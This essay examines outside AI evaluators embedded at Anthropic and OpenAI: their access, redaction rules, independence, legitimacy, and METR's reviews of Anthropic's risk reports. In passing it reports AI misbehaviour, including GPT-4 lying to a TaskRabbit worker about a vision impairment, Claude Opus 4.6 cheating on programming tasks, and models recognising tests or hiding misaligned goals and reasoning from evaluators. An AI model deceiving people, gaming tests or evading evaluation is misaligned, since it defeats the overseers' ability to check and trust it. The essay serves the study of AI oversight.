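# Outside evaluators with access but no veto: independence and legitimacy

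## What an outside evaluator without a veto can do

A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that examines an AI developer's models, safeguards or practices. For years these organisations relied mostly on released products and published documents. In the autumn of 2026 two leading developers began to give them inside access. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access much like an employee's. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed a month later, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four outside assessors. *Embedded evaluators* like these work inside the developer for a sustained period, with some of the access its staff have. They can inspect, test and, within limits, publish, but they have no *veto*, meaning the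 power to stop or delay a training run, the internal use of a model or its release.

Anthropic says it uses this arrangement because it wants to account publicly for its decisions, but some of the information behind them would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. The evaluator therefore reads what the public cannot and publishes evidence and conclusions that the public can use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that many details that bear on safety are properly confidential and take an expert to interpret, and that companies in other industries have a poor record of checking themselves. Several of the paper's authors have a stake in this conclusion because they work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the four organisations that OpenAI has since admitted. The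 argument is still a good one, but its weakness is that the public now depends on a go-between the company picked.

### From observing to blocking

An outsider working inside a company might have the power to observe, test, advise the company, publish, refer a matter to an authority, or block a decision. This list runs roughly from the least to the most direct influence on the company's decisions.

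An outside evaluator can observe a company by reading documents, following decisions and talking to staff. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), about an agreement with the consulting firm, describes evaluators who watch models during training and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Tests from outside the company cannot check those commitments, because questioning a model does not reveal whether its developer followed its own rules before releasing it.

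An outside evaluator can run its own tests, which give it evidence that the company did not prepare. Researchers typically give a system a series of questions or scenarios and study the responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*; some tests look for dangerous abilities, others for bad behaviour. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of human control over AI, told NPR that results often reveal little beyond the setting of the test.

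An evaluator can advise a company by giving it findings and leaving the decision to the company. Goodfire, a lab that studies the inner workings of models, will mostly do this at OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish what it learns. Such advice may improve safety more than any public report, but it gives outsiders no grounds for trust because they never see it.

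An outside evaluator can influence customers, investors, legislators and the developer's own staff by publishing a finding, which the company then has to answer in front of them.

Referral means taking a matter to a body that can act on it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a modest form of this. The nonprofit lab may take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's findings in full. Transluce calls the committee independent, but it is part of OpenAI's own governance. Referral to a regulator or a court would be stronger, but the evaluator would need a law to support it. NPR found no law that requires third-party evaluation, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends it to large developers.

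If any outsider can block a model, it is a government. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its models, and the Commerce Department later lifted the order, according to Reuters' *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. Anthropic has since proposed that the government be able to ask a court to block a model when a review finds a serious risk. Under this proposal, an evaluator could supply the evidence, officials would bring the case and a judge would decide.

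An evaluator without a veto can observe, test, advise and publish as far as its contract allows, and can refer a matter to a higher authority if one is ready to receive it. It can achieve things only by changing someone else's mind. The company also grants most of these powers and can take them back. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. The evaluator doesn't need the company's permission to withdraw publicly and say why, though a confidentiality clause may limit how much it can explain.

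### Independence, access and control of the report

Accountants separate two kinds of independence. An evaluator has *independence in fact* when the company it examines does not sway its judgement, and *independence in appearance* when an informed outsider would have no good reason to suspect such sway. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with AI companies. That incentive could affect its independence in fact, even if no outsider notices. Accenture has a problem with independence in appearance, because NPR reported that the firm has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its tools to other companies. Readers of Accenture's report would wonder whether that relationship swayed its evaluators, even if the evaluators are honest.

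An evaluator's independence and its legitimacy can diverge because observers can't directly see whether its judgment is biased. They judge from money, careers and friendships, and such ties are hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies already.

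*Access* covers what an evaluator may see, whom it may question and what it may test. OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo Research may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). *Scope* covers which questions an evaluator may examine and who sets them. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, cut the scope of its assessment of OpenAI's Astra model, for which OpenAI had agreed to five business days but allowed four. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Generous access does not make up for a narrow scope, because an evaluator instructed to look at one training run will learn little about anything else, even if it can go anywhere in the company.

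*Redaction* is the removal of information from a report at the company's request. Transluce's agreement, for example, lets OpenAI ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. *Editorial control* is the company's power to approve, change or block the report itself. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier need its approval to publish, while METR can publish without approval and can publicly dispute redactions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

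In practice, redaction can have much the same effect as editorial control, though the two are clearly distinct on paper. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites a person with knowledge of past dealings, who said that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk. If the evidence is cut and the conclusion stays, readers have to take the conclusion on faith. Transluce has a partial remedy, since it may say publicly if the cuts meaningfully affected its conclusions. It has no remedy for another clause in the same agreement, which bars it from publishing any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

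### Legitimacy and the ritual of inspection

Many people will think better of Anthropic when they hear that METR has office space there, though they will have learned almost nothing about its models. The company gains *legitimacy*, and the usual definition comes from Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995). *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016) quotes it as a "generalized perception or assumption" that an entity's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms, values, beliefs and definitions of some social system. Suchman distinguished three forms. People may grant an organisation pragmatic legitimacy because it serves their interests, moral legitimacy because they approve of it morally, or cognitive legitimacy because it makes sense to them and they no longer question it.

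By this definition, legitimacy depends on how the audience sees a company, so it need not match the quality of the company's safety process. Suchman, who co-wrote the later review, has also recommended dropping the word "desirable", because it makes legitimacy hard to distinguish from status and reputation. A developer may need only people's acceptance that it can properly continue its work, not its evaluators' admiration.

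Deephouse and colleagues describe how the public can come to accept an organisation because another body has checked it. Consumers take an old food company for granted, but much of their acceptance rests on regular inspections by a state agency and its recent approval, which few consumers ever look up. Deephouse and colleagues also note that endorsement often takes the form of a formal relationship between organisations. This is a problem for an evaluator, because its contract can count as approval before any testing has begun. *Implied endorsement* is approval that others infer from an evaluator's presence, whether or not the evaluator gave it. A company has the strongest incentive to seek it when its legitimacy is in dispute, as OpenAI's was. Shortly before OpenAI named its assessors, California had sued it over incidents in which it lost control of its agents.

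The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the classic account of inspection as ceremony in a 1977 article on formal structure as "myth and ceremony". They argued that organisations adopt departments, plans and procedures partly because society regards these as marks of a well-run organisation. The structures bring resources and support even where they do nothing for the work. Organisations therefore tend to "decouple" their formal structure, which satisfies outsiders, from how they actually work. Close inspection would expose the gap, so they avoid it or turn it into ceremony. They gain an account that "protects the organization from having its conduct questioned", in a passage quoted by Deephouse and colleagues. Meyer and Rowan thought this most likely where outsiders cannot easily measure results, as in schools, and AI safety fits that description fairly well. Their theory does not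 establish that any given inspection is empty, and an empty inspection can look the same to outsiders as a thorough one.

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, examined auditing from the inspectors' side in *The Audit Society* (1997). In Britain, audit had spread from company accounts to hospitals and universities, among other places. An auditor can rarely check the work itself, so the organisation produces records for the auditor to check, and attention shifts from the work to the internal system that is supposed to control it. The audit reassures people, and when it fails they tend to call for more audit. Power saw two ways for it to go wrong. The organisation may keep the audit separate from its real work, much as Meyer and Rowan would expect, or the audit may come to dominate the work, so that staff try to satisfy its measures and neglect what they were meant to measure. Brundage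 and colleagues have a similar worry when they warn that AI auditing could decline into box-ticking. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI is a small test of Power's argument because it checks the company's own alignment evaluations. Transluce can also run some of its own tests on the models, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on the company's records.

### How far a clean report should move belief

Suppose an outsider wants to know whether a developer's safety process is sound, meaning that it does what the developer claims. An evaluator then publishes a clean report, one that finds no serious fault. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in belief:

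posterior odds = prior odds × P(clean report | sound process) / P(clean report | unsound process)

Odds here are the probability that the process is sound divided by the probability that it is unsound, so a belief of 50% means odds of 1. The fraction divides the chance that a sound process earns a clean report by the chance that an unsound one does.

The numbers that follow are illustrative and measure no real evaluator. A strong evaluator passes 95% of sound processes and catches 80% of unsound ones, so it passes the other 20%. A pass is therefore 0.95 / 0.20, or 4.75, times as likely for a sound process as for an unsound one. If a reader initially thinks a process is 50% likely to be sound, a pass raises that belief to 4.75 / 5.75, or about 83%. If the evaluator's scope is so narrow that it catches only 20% of unsound processes, the ratio falls to 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, and a pass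 raises the belief only to about 54%, even though the two evaluators' reports could be identical word for word.

| Evaluator (illustrative) | Chance that a sound process gets a clean report | Chance that an unsound process gets one | Belief after a clean report | Belief after an adverse report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 95% | 20% | 83% | 6% |
| Narrow scope | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Strong, but the company turns half of all adverse reports into clean ones | 97.5% | 60% | 62% | 6% |

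In the table, a clean report from an evaluator with a narrow scope raises belief by four points, while an adverse report lowers it by thirty. Developers could fairly complain about this asymmetry, but they can fix it by widening the scope.

Editorial control makes clean reports less informative because some of them may be softened adverse reports. If a company can soften half of the adverse reports until they read as clean, the confidence supported by a clean report from the strong evaluator falls from 83% to 62%, and readers cannot tell which reports were softened. If the company can only suppress reports, a missing report is evidence of an adverse finding, provided people knew a report was due. This is a good argument for announcing an engagement and its terms beforehand, as Transluce did.

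The same rule applies if "admits evaluators" takes the place of "clean report". If sound and unsound companies admit evaluators equally often, the fraction is 1 and belief stays at 50%. That may be close to the current situation, now that six companies, including Google and Meta, have signed a White House pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Outsiders would learn something from admission only if it were riskier for an unsound company. If 90% of sound companies and 60% of unsound ones agreed to it, belief would rise to 60%. Requests for deep access would probably produce that sort of difference, though requests for a short pilot with a small agenda probably would not.

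Adding evaluators helps less if they all check the same things. If four narrow evaluators make independent errors, four clean reports would raise belief that a process is sound from 50% to about 67%, still well short of what one strong evaluator would achieve. If they share a blind spot, the last three reports add nothing. If they divide the work so that each catches a different fifth of the unsound processes, four clean reports raise belief to about 80%.

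How often an evaluator catches a problem depends in practice mostly on how far it has to take the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" on roughly this basis. At the lower levels auditors rely on what the company provides, while at the highest they could rule out serious deception by it. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and regard the top two as not yet feasible. An unsound process is also more likely to get a clean report if the model behaves well only when tested, however diligent the evaluator is. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that developers are losing the ability to evaluate them in settings where the models believe they are unobserved.

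An evaluator's report can also change the company's conduct, but the formula treats the company's soundness as fixed. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again before a developer decides on release. An evaluator who finds a fault in the first round and sees it fixed by the third has made the process sounder, but the clean final report doesn't show this. Staff who expect an outsider to read the incident log may keep it more carefully or write less in it.

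Belief in outside evaluators can also change conduct for the worse. Reuters describes AI companies as pitching them as a guardrail that lets the companies develop AI safely without slowing down. If legislators accept evaluators in place of a law, a developer with a weak process escapes a real constraint by providing little more than office space. Anthropic maintains that embedded evaluators do not reduce its own accountability, and its request that courts be able to block dangerous models counts in its favour.

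## How early evaluations by the nonprofit METR were cited

METR faced the problem of implied endorsement long before Anthropic gave it office space. In 2024 it had to explain publicly that it had not audited the companies whose models it had tested. It later wrote a series of reviews of Anthropic's safety reports. These contain both agreement and objections, so readers can check whether other people cite the agreement or the objections.

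METR began as ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. According to METR's *Updates*, the team announced its plan to separate from the center in September 2023. That December it took the name METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. The Audacious Project, which raises money from philanthropists, backed it in 2024, and in August 2026 METR reported new commitments of about $71 million over six months.

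Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work. It does accept access to models and free tokens, the units companies use to measure model usage. It uses the tokens for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. Critics cited in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic while relying on the company's cooperation.

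### The GPT-4 tests

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, ARC Evals tested early versions of it for what OpenAI called power-seeking, including whether the model could make money, copy itself to new servers and avoid shutdown without a person's help. The team connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and hand work to copies of itself. They then tested it on smaller tasks that these abilities would require, such as carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing a language model on a new server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. In one trial, a TaskRabbit worker asked whether it was a robot, and the model claimed to have a vision impairment.

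OpenAI described this work in GPT-4's system card, the document on risks and safeguards that it published with the model. It reported that, in preliminary tests, GPT-4 had been ineffective at replicating itself and acquiring resources on its own. It also disclosed that ARC Evals could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the tasks) and never had access to the version that OpenAI released. The released version could handle longer texts, which was relevant to some of the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require testing the final version with fine-tuning, and added that taking part in its testing did not mean endorsing its plans.

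The original citation was fair. The tests could easily have missed a dangerous ability, so GPT-4's failure on them was weak evidence that the released model was safe, and OpenAI more or less admitted this. A shorter account, that an outside group checked GPT-4 before its release, is also true but sounds far more reassuring.

### What METR said in 2024

In 2024, METR clarified that it had not audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude and was not providing meaningful oversight of the labs. It had worked under nondisclosure agreements and without the access that a proper evaluation requires. METR later said it had wanted to correct the belief that it had official oversight relationships with all the labs and would speak up if anything really concerning happened. It did not want to "safety-wash" the companies by accident.

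This belief could lead people to mistake METR's silence for good news. Under a nondisclosure agreement, METR could have found something alarming and said nothing.

An Anthropic employee then cited the disclaimer in an online discussion to argue that a strong outside audit was not a real option because no third party could yet perform one. METR replied that this conclusion would be misleading. It said that it was short of staff, but that the labs' unwillingness to share access and information was the bigger obstacle. It suggested some less laborious ways to start, such as having an embedded METR employee observe a lab's processes.

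### Reviewing Anthropic's case for safety

In October 2025 METR published its first review of an Anthropic risk report, a new kind of document in which the company argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. METR read Anthropic's argument, asked for more evidence and judged whether the conclusion followed, rather than building its own case.

The first report concerned sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning actions the models might take on their own that would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk to be very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the unredacted report, an internal team's draft critique, and sample data from its tests of the models' behaviour, and it answered questions in writing and on calls. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm.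 METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, in order to catch any misrepresentation, but had managed only one interview by the time it published.

The checklist revealed a mistake. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the models' *chain of thought*, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for suspicious reasoning may learn to hide it. METR had no power to order an investigation, but when it asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

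Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions, using four criteria:

- **Scope:** what kind of material the company removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR accepted the company's stated reasons.
- **Balance:** whether the cuts weighed the company's legitimate interests reasonably against society's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether any of the missing text bore on METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

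METR found the redactions fairly small, properly marked and reasonable on balance. The only ones that mattered to its assessment concerned how much more computing power, adjusted for better training methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared this information with its reviewers. The public had to trust METR's assessment of the computing estimates, which METR had to take on trust from Anthropic because it could not directly verify them.

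METR agreed that the risk was low and thought the evidence as a whole was strong enough to support that conclusion. It still had three significant objections, down from six in an earlier draft. Two concerned the possibility that a model might learn to pursue a bad goal, or to recognise that it is in a test, by something like instinct, without ever writing the thought down where Anthropic could read it. The third was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning a future model's training data.

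METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR again read the redacted passages and a draft internal critique, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It was more confident in this conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

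METR was "Uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's assessment. It expected the model to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and it knew of some milder misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught. On one set of long programming tasks, the model cheated in more than 10% of METR's runs. METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself.

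This report had five redactions. METR accepted all of them, though it found one label incomplete and thought some of the information in one passage could be public with little downside. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published other information that it shared with METR privately but left out of the report. The four criteria therefore cover text that a company writes and then redacts, and a company can avoid them by leaving sensitive information out of the report from the start.

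METR's next review covered a section of Anthropic's February 2026 report on whether Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, could cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research and development. The section had no redactions for METR to judge, but it relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic kept private. METR read a supplement with some of that evidence, including an internal review and the questions from a staff survey.

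Anthropic's argument relied mostly on a survey, because its models had become too good for most of its autonomy tests to be informative. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as below a 50% chance. An employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 1%. The survey's title and wording may also have nudged people towards low answers.

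Five of the 16 survey participants did not choose "unlikely" at first. Anthropic followed up with those five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In March, METR repeated that all five had changed their answers. When METR reviewed the survey again, it learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) listed the miscount as a significant issue. The miscount changes little about the risk, but it shows that an evaluator can repeat a company's mistake in good faith and can correct it by examining the same material for longer.

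METR agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only that evidence. Its own tests helped persuade it, as did months of public use with no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Evidence from public use does not exist when a developer decides whether to release a model, so an agreement that rests on it comes too late to inform that decision.

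Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had less material to work with in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 report. They described their review, published on October 20, as relatively lightweight. They had begun it before Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR, and expected different terms in future. A review that followed on November 5 drew on extensive internal data. Anthropic redacted nothing from the October text. The August report itself, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. METR had raised a similar objection in both of its earlier reviews on sabotage.

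METR had no veto over Anthropic's models, and Anthropic could block publication of all three of METR's reviews from March to October 2026. The published reviews are therefore ones that Anthropic chose not to block. METR could say at any time that the March and May reviews were under way, which made it harder for Anthropic to suppress them quietly. In March, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and it has said that it wants to limit Anthropic's redaction rights. Anthropic also decides whether the reviews continue. Its current policy, as quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is only to "work towards a practice of" seeking public external review.

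METR also tested how Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their own AI agents. It ran two three-week exercises in 2026, for which the companies let METR staff work on internal systems.

### Who repeated the objections

Anthropic published METR's 2025 review alongside its own report, so anyone could read the objections. In the opening summary of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) state that the risk is very low and then mention "an independent review by METR" without telling readers what METR thought. Most people would correctly assume that METR agreed, but they wouldn't know that it had three significant objections.

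METR's own announcement had a similar emphasis. It opened with the agreement and the unusual degree of access, and the limits came further down. One serious limit was that METR had taken many of Anthropic's claims on good faith, and its methods would not hold up against a developer who tried to game the review. One commentator replied that they had not yet read the report in detail, but still gave Anthropic credit for seeming to have done a pretty good job, at least on procedure. The same person saw a large risk that a company might choose a biased reviewer.

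METR's objections got more attention a year later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz included both the objections and METR's agreement in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*: "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". These few examples can't show how most people cite METR. But METR's reviews had also become harder to quote selectively. Its summary in May gave the inadequate evidence as the main finding and repeated that complaint alongside its agreement. In 2026 METR also began to publish two versions of a review, one of Anthropic's report as METR first received it and one that took account of the company's corrections. METR (2026) advised readers to use the first, which preserves objections that Anthropic later resolved.

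METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026. The most important change was in its reasons, which the verdicts alone don't show. In October it thought Anthropic's evidence was good enough, but by May it no longer did, and it agreed for other reasons.

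## METR's evaluators inside Anthropic

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and he pledged that Anthropic would give independent evaluators access like an employee's. According to Reuters, he said the evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same kind of access, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

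The pledge went well beyond the terms at the time, which let Anthropic block METR's reviews. But Amodei's phrase left open whether the company could still redact parts of a report, and much of the argument that followed was about this.

### Accenture's Faculty, the first evaluator named

On September 18, Anthropic named a commercial firm, Accenture, rather than METR as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would red-team Anthropic's models, which means trying to make them misbehave in order to expose their flaws. It would also assess whether the models behave as intended and test the safeguards around them. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as promising access "comparable to an employee's" but admitting that the exact details were "still being worked out". Under the agreement,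 Anthropic can bring in other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers.

Anthropic pays for this work directly. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic defended paying directly because the work is important and urgent, and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also has other business with Anthropic, whose tools it promotes. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter asking, among other things, that evaluators have no other significant business with the leading developers.

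A month later Anthropic set out its own standard that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that it could probably lose Anthropic as a client without much trouble. That is less clear for Faculty, which would do the work and presumably use the money to grow. Faculty would depend less on any single client if other developers hired it too.

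### The contract talks

In mid-October Reuters reported, citing two anonymous people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. The sources said that as late as October 5, more than three weeks after Amodei's essay, both companies were still asking for strict editorial control. By October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

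The companies were afraid that published findings would give away trade secrets, and that people who had worked inside one company would carry its secrets to a rival. One proposal was to have the company's employees watch the embedded teams as they worked, but staff will be slower to admit a problem to an evaluator when a colleague is listening. Another was to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, though there are too few qualified evaluators to give every company its own. METR has since become an assessor at OpenAI as well, so whatever Anthropic settled on does not stop METR as an organisation from working with competitors. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, raised the opposite concern when he welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities.

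Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately characterise all of its discussions. It said it had told evaluators it already knew, in current talks, that they control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish. With new firms, it kept the right to comment on and approve reports while the evaluators learned how its models work and the two sides got used to each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

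Neither reply contradicts much of what Reuters reported. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers, and OpenAI denied only one kind of control. Reuters had also seen a contract, of a kind the companies already use, that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the contract defines "confidential" broadly, this clause gives the company most of the control that a right of approval would.

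### The October terms

Anthropic announced METR's access on October 15. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. This help from staff may matter more than the laptops, because a newcomer to a large company can open thousands of documents and still not know which are important until somebody explains.

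Anthropic has given up the right to block what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can still require redactions on narrowly defined grounds. METR may then tell readers what kind of material was redacted and whether it thinks the redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the material. Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks.

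METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system that Anthropic is still developing.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluators placed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for narrowly scoped investigations | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can publicly challenge the redactions | None named |
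| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

The press accounts differ on whether METR can see certain material. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, an early version of the Reuters story, lists customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture as grounds for redaction. That would let METR read the material, take it into account and tell the public that something is missing. The later Reuters version describes customer data, privileged information and model architecture as off limits, in which case METR cannot use them at all and may not know what it has missed. Customer data probably matters little to most questions about risk. Architecture could matter more, for instance to an evaluator who wants to know whether a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

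The day before the announcement, METR had published proposals for such work, saying that developers should allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments, and should be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews let an employee contradict the company's account without a manager hearing about it. METR told Reuters that its report would "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work".

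SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has a much weaker position. It is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it cannot publish its review without Anthropic's approval. It had already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

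A trial period makes some sense, especially on this subject, because a careless paragraph about biological weapons could do real harm. But Anthropic could prevent that by redacting the paragraph, without controlling the conclusions. The trial also gives an evaluator that hopes for promotion a reason to go easy on Anthropic, which decides whether to promote it. METR no longer faces quite this pressure, though Anthropic could presumably move it down a tier or end the arrangement.

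Faculty's position is less clear. In September Anthropic promised Faculty access comparable to an employee's, but in October it described its partnerships with evaluators other than METR as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

### The reports of November 5

Three weeks after the announcement, METR published two reports that drew on an unusual amount of Anthropic's internal data. The longer investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own AI development. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build better models could reach extreme and risky capabilities quite suddenly. Outsiders can hardly study this speedup, since most of the relevant work happens on models that nobody outside the company has seen.

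METR worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. Its staff put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic showed them figures on training, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, as well as test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected, as Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores for them.

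Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, where a grader can check the answer. Some of the team disagreed, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Much of the evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score for each model. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had before.

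| Measure | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |
| Index scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index scores with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's published figure for its Haiku 5.5 model, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |

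The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. A different assumption about the spread of task difficulty can lower the estimate to 1.1, barely any acceleration, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, in which case a return to normal would look like a speed-up. But benchmark scores have sometimes risen more slowly than models' real-world effects, so METR may have underestimated the change.

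Inside access improved the estimate in one way. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone with only the public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The unreleased models' scores make that argument much harder to maintain. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so by changing its mind after seeing the data, the team at least did more than confirm what it already believed.

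METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but was very uncertain. If Anthropic is twice as fast as before, the simplest reading of that guess is that it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the most important. Researchers mostly use the models as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

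In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff gave far higher estimates for their own work, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. An evaluator seeking attention could have put that figure in its headline. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and because a faster employee does not make a company faster to the same degree. For example, ten experiments that take an hour each to set up may still have to wait for the same computers.

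### How the public risk report understated the pace

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes the private version as less certain. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

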